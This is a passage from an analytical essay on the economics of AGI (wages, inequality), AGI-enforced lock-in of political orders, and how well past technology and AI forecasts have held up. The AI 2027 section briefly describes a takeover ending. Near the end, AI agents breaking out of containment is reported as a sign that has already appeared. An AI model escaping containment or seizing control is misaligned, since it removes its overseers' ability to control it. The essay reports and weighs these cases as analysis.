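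Fortune (2026) stressed another of his results, that much of today's work may never be automated. Such work stays with people because it isn't worth the computing power, but it pays less than the machine would cost.

In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), by contrast, human wages fall to zero as AGI capital grows. Part of the argument is that this capital comes to dominate the formula for output, but that shows only that labour's *share* of output falls to zero. The wage itself could still rise, stay constant or fall. For example, it rises if output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, fixed at 1. When *K* is 100, the wage is 11 and labour gets 9% of output. When *K* is 10,000, the wage is 101 and labour gets 1%.

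*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that how wages change depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If the economy needs all its tasks together, it does more of the tasks only people can do, which may raise wages for a while. But this work produces data that AI uses to learn those tasks too, so wages eventually stagnate.

Both that result and Restrepo's depend on what is scarce. Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land. If machines and people had to share limited land, each extra machine would add less than the last, and wages could fall as they do for ems. A positive wage also might not buy enough to live on.

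Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would own the machines. In the past, the rich couldn't keep getting further ahead just by accumulating capital, because capital needed workers to use it. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so accumulating them made each hammer less valuable and each worker more valuable. If robots could use the hammers themselves, this would no longer happen, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

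They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. They suggest that after full automation it might settle at something like 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. If the rich earned more on their savings, the coefficient would keep rising. If two equal fortunes grew at 7% and 5% a year, the first would be nearly seven times as large as the second after a century and more than forty times as large after two.

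The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that the problem involves many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, whether returns really differ and who ends up paying a tax. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether all national income goes to the owners of capital.

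Labour's shrinking share of income is therefore the most robust of these results, provided that machines can do all the work and keep multiplying. Wages depend on scarcity, and inequality depends on saving, returns and taxes. Even the gains from trade are uncertain. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade between agents of different ability and finds that, in any equilibrium, the superintelligent agents bring no economic benefit to weaker agents or to people. In Restrepo's model, however, people benefit from working alongside machines.

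In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people making economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. An important one here is that owners will keep what they own. Shares have value only while somebody enforces the owner's claim to them, and a superintelligence, or a government with one, might not do so.

### Orders that last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked how long someone could use AGI to enforce a set of rules. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions persist for a very long time because those in power can preserve them. Under the report's definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run future is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards.

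The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal
2. give that AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making every police and military robot obey the constitution
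3. store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions haven't drifted away from its goals.

It would be as if Americans could settle arguments about their constitution by summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Past regimes couldn't do this because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and new inventions or foreign armies upset their plans. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove all these causes of change. A digital Stalin wouldn't age, and could fill the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't need to spy on them. Inventions would become rarer as there was less left to invent, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

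A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Success depends on how quickly the risk falls. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, a regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, this halving would require the yearly risk to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time.

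A regime can last for cosmic periods only if its risk of collapse stays extremely low. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it needs an average yearly risk below about one in 1.4 billion. Perfect copying helps with some risks, because undamaged copies can replace a damaged one, but it doesn't help with a mistake that every copy shares. Holden Karnofsky had relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in a weak point of that argument and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

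People could also copy a judge exactly and still not know how that judge would rule on a new kind of case. A constitution written before there were digital people might not make clear whether a million copies of one voter get a million votes. The AGI would settle the question, perhaps permanently, in a way the constitution's writers might not have predicted. The drafting might also be rushed. In Forethought's thought experiment, which squeezes the last hundred years into ten, the end of the European empires produces 30 new states with written constitutions within a year.

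Another objection is that history has always been in flux, so the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles in a slot. This is a good reply to the claim that change must continue, but it gives forecasters limited help, because before the ball settles they know that it will stay where it lands but not where it will land. Lock-in would similarly help someone living a thousand years from now predict the world a million years from now, but it would not make either period much easier to predict today. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, which leaves two thirds undecided.

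### Which theory applies?

These theories give different answers to the same questions because they assume different distributions of power.

| | One dominant power | Many competitors | A frozen order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the use of a spare asteroid? | The values of whoever won | Whatever earns the best return | The property rules in force when the order froze |
| What happens to values that are expensive to live by? | They last if the winner holds them | Those who hold them fall behind | They last if the rules protect them |
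| What should a forecaster study now? | Who might win, and what they want | The costs of copying, energy and land | Who will write the rules |

A theory can therefore be accurate in the case it describes and still give a poor forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that many competitors remain, and a 95% chance that Hanson's wage formula holds if they do. The formula then supports only about a 29% probability of near-subsistence wages, though the total could be higher if other cases also produce them.

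The cases can also overlap or follow one another. A competition might produce a winner, who then makes the result permanent. Rivals might instead sign a treaty and build AGIs to enforce it. MacAskill thinks this could be possible if both sides could inspect the AGIs' goals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles each one first could keep it indefinitely, so the order would last without a winner or a treaty.

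Speed also affects which case is likely. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into dominance in this way, whereas Hanson has long doubted that any one group would get so far ahead. The lead would disappear if the rival could steal the leader's software, since downloading a copy would take a few hours however large the lead was.

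## The record of long-range and AI forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the world after superintelligence. But many older forecasts about technology and politics can now be checked, and their accuracy gives some idea of how far ahead people can predict.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Some of the forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the real figure was about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is hard to check, because "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions.

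Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's forecasts right is a good record for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the trend, so it is hard to tell how difficult the questions were. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little incentive to be right.

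### Science fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid some of these problems in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the research group Arb to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction and not for being right about the future. Arb went through 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and scored predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

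Karnofsky gives separate figures for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| | Correct, all predictions | Correct, technology alone | Correct, economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
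| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did better on technology alone. This fits Bostrom's view that capabilities are easier to foresee than how people will use them, although the samples are small and Arb left out predictions it found ambiguous. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

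Karnofsky thinks the overall record is "fine". Dan Luu is much less impressed by futurists. He sampled from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions were accurate, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. He thinks futurists do badly when they apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they know little about. Most of the people he found to be more accurate had deep knowledge of a field, but he chose them from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

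These percentages depend heavily on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time, and Luu got his 7% by checking a list that a supporter had cited for that claim. Other graders, whose work Karnofsky summarises, found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were true about as often as false, and that his predictions about 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

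The percentages also depend on the difficulty of the questions, since anyone could get a perfect score by predicting only near-certain events, such as the Sun rising. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, which Caplan earned largely by betting against other people's wild predictions.

### Twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported a better-designed test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people had made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

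The researchers used the Brier score. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*f* − *x*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, and the other forecasters averaged 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

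On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and the error grew two and a half times as fast with each year ahead. Still, both groups beat the average rate. This is good evidence against the view that nobody can forecast politics more than a few years ahead, and it suggests that how far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject.

The result about nuclear weapons rests on only three changes of status, though, those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". If an intelligence explosion squeezed a century of change into ten years, borders might no longer change slowly.

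The study's forecasts of nuclear war may be the most relevant to superintelligence, because nuclear war and superintelligence would both be drastic changes with no close precedent. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that someone's low estimate of an unprecedented event is right.

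### Vinge's forecasts

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. As of December 2026, his wider window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. His forecast has done better than that of Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century.

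Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same range as his own forecast. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, we should therefore attribute the success of his forecast mostly to the hardware trend.

He also listed symptoms that people should see as the Singularity approached:

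- **Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until "true" technological unemployment arrived.** The first part is happening, since AI now writes software and proves theorems. The second part isn't, or at least not yet on any large scale.
- **Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace.** This may be right, but it is too vague to score. Vinge himself allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
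- **Other creative people would come to share the science fiction writers' difficulty.** He had heard comic book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once technology could make anything visible. Nobody seems to have measured this one.

In the same essay, Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far this looks wrong, since people work closely with AI but the rapid progress has been in AI itself.

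In 1998, Vinge wrote that if engineers began to use "non-deterministic, biological approaches" on very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way. In ten or fifteen years, he added, the most powerful systems might then best be described in animal or at least biological terms.

Vinge's forecast gave a date between 2008 and 2013, when the largest computer systems were still mostly ordinary software that people had written line by line. By 2026 the forecast looks largely right about the kind of change, but roughly a decade early. Developers train neural networks on examples instead of writing out their rules, and a model can give different answers to the same question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic titled a paper about the inner workings of one of their models *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

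Vinge also described what failure would look like in a 2007 talk. The symptoms included increasingly spectacular failures of large software projects, followed by falling demand for better hardware because nobody could make proper use of it. Demand for the most advanced chips has instead grown enormously. This is evidence against the particular failure he described, but progress could still stall for another reason.

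### AI 2027 and its predecessor

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that stopped at 2026. In April 2025, he and several colleagues published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. Understanding AI summarises the scenario as one in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself, leading to superhuman abilities and an extreme acceleration of science and economic growth.

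The scenario in AI 2027 reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, but AI 2027 warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, because later events are further away and the effects of AI start to compound in 2027. It has two endings, one in which the AI companies keep racing and AI takes over, and one in which they slow down and people keep control. So even this very specific forecast gives a pace but leaves the most important outcome open.

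A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. It is fairer to score the details separately or to ask whether the general pace was right.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. At that pace, the superintelligence that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But this extrapolates into the part of the scenario that its authors trust least, and a feedback loop could easily change the pace.

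In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

### Faster than almost anyone expected

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

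He is open about his own misses. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September, and he had not expected 97% until 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that by early March 2026 she already thought her forecast for that year was much too conservative. The research group METR, where she works, measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In January, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours roughly half the time, and Cotra forecast that this length would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. On the old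 trend, that increase should have taken about eight months, but the two models came out two and a half months apart.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. FrontierMath has a similar problem now that AI scores 94%. Forecasters often choose a benchmark because it gives a precise answer, and then the benchmark becomes too easy for the models before the forecast date.

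The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

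These errors are not independent and may be closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of separate ones, so they are weaker evidence than so many errors would otherwise be. Todd explains that progress had sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Many forecasters put their estimates between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed again, most of these forecasts would have been too high.

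Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By September it had settled five prominent forecasts and counted four as misses, all of which predicted too much too soon. The site deliberately tracks the loudest public predictions, so its results don't represent forecasters in general. The misses also differ in kind. The forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 was perhaps a year early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 is already five years late, and may have been wrong about the job itself.

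### 2027 or 2050?

Current forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people disagree by decades. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts for a milestone well short of superintelligence. Assuming the milestone is reached this century, the median expert forecast 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

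Part of the gap comes from definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that the panel's milestone requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. By contrast, the *State of AI Report* published in October predicts "AGI 2027" with no definition, so it is hard to see how anyone will score it next year. The report does score its own predictions, and it counted two of the ten from the year before as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

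The panel answered in April and May, before this autumn's results in mathematics. Its members may also tend to underestimate progress. In August 2025, Todd thought FrontierMath scores would take about five years to reach the high nineties, and they nearly did so in one. If the panel's remaining 24 years were also five times too long, the date would be about 2031.

But there is no good reason to apply exactly that correction. Mathematics is unusually easy to train AI on because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody can check so quickly whether a manager made the right decision. The record is a reason to expect the milestone earlier than 2050, but not in any particular year.

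### Errors about when and errors about what

A forecast can name the right event but give the wrong date, as the survey answer of 2054 did, or it can be wrong about the event itself, as Asimov's prediction of hovering cars was.

It can take a long time to tell whether a forecast is wrong altogether or only wrong about the date. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, remaining life expectancy would grow by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Luu notes that the date has slipped by more than a year per year. As long as that continues, Kurzweil can always say that he was only wrong about the date.

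A mistaken idea of what will happen can also lead a forecaster to get the timing wrong. Todd underestimated AI's progress in mathematics partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This misunderstanding of the ability made his predicted date too late.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes people who correctly predicted the order of events. Twenty years ago, he writes, many computer scientists dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world without warning. They expected signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, and then AI solving major mathematical problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared.

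This is a recollection, not a dated forecast, so it may be tidier than what people said at the time. The signs also don't show that a takeover will follow, since a clever but harmless AI would solve major mathematical problems too. The escapes from containment are more worrying because they are less likely in a world where AI stays under control.

Most AI forecasts on record are about when machines would reach some level of ability, usually one chosen beforehand. Someone who correctly predicted the month superintelligence arrived would have shown great skill at forecasting dates, but would have given us little reason to trust their account of what comes next. For the same reason, forecasters' many wrong dates are not much evidence for the strong unknowability claim.

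Arb's and Tetlock's studies test what people can foresee in a world where people made all the important decisions and the forecasters were about as clever as the people they were forecasting. None of the scored forecasts is about a world after superintelligence, so at most they can refute the general argument that people can never say anything useful about the distant future.

### Machines that forecast

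AI systems have recently become good forecasters. In a 2023 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-4's forecasts were not statistically better than assigning every question a probability of 50%. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

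If a prediction horizon depends on the observer, better observers might be able to predict further ahead. These results don't yet show that AI systems can do this. Matching professionals on questions settled within months doesn't mean predicting further ahead than they can, and no AI system has a long record on questions that take 25 years to settle.

Averaging many AI forecasts could help, however. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at a range of 25 years, probably because it cancelled out random errors. An AI system could now easily produce a thousand forecasts instead of 34. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove shared mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging even a million copies' forecasts can only cut the total variance in half.

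AI may also let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes. They could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it thousands of questions about 2015, and have a 25-year track record within weeks. They could then repeat the test with other starting dates to see which subjects stay predictable the longest. The hard part would be keeping later text out of the training data, because any text about later events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, would give the model information that a forecaster in 1990 didn't have.
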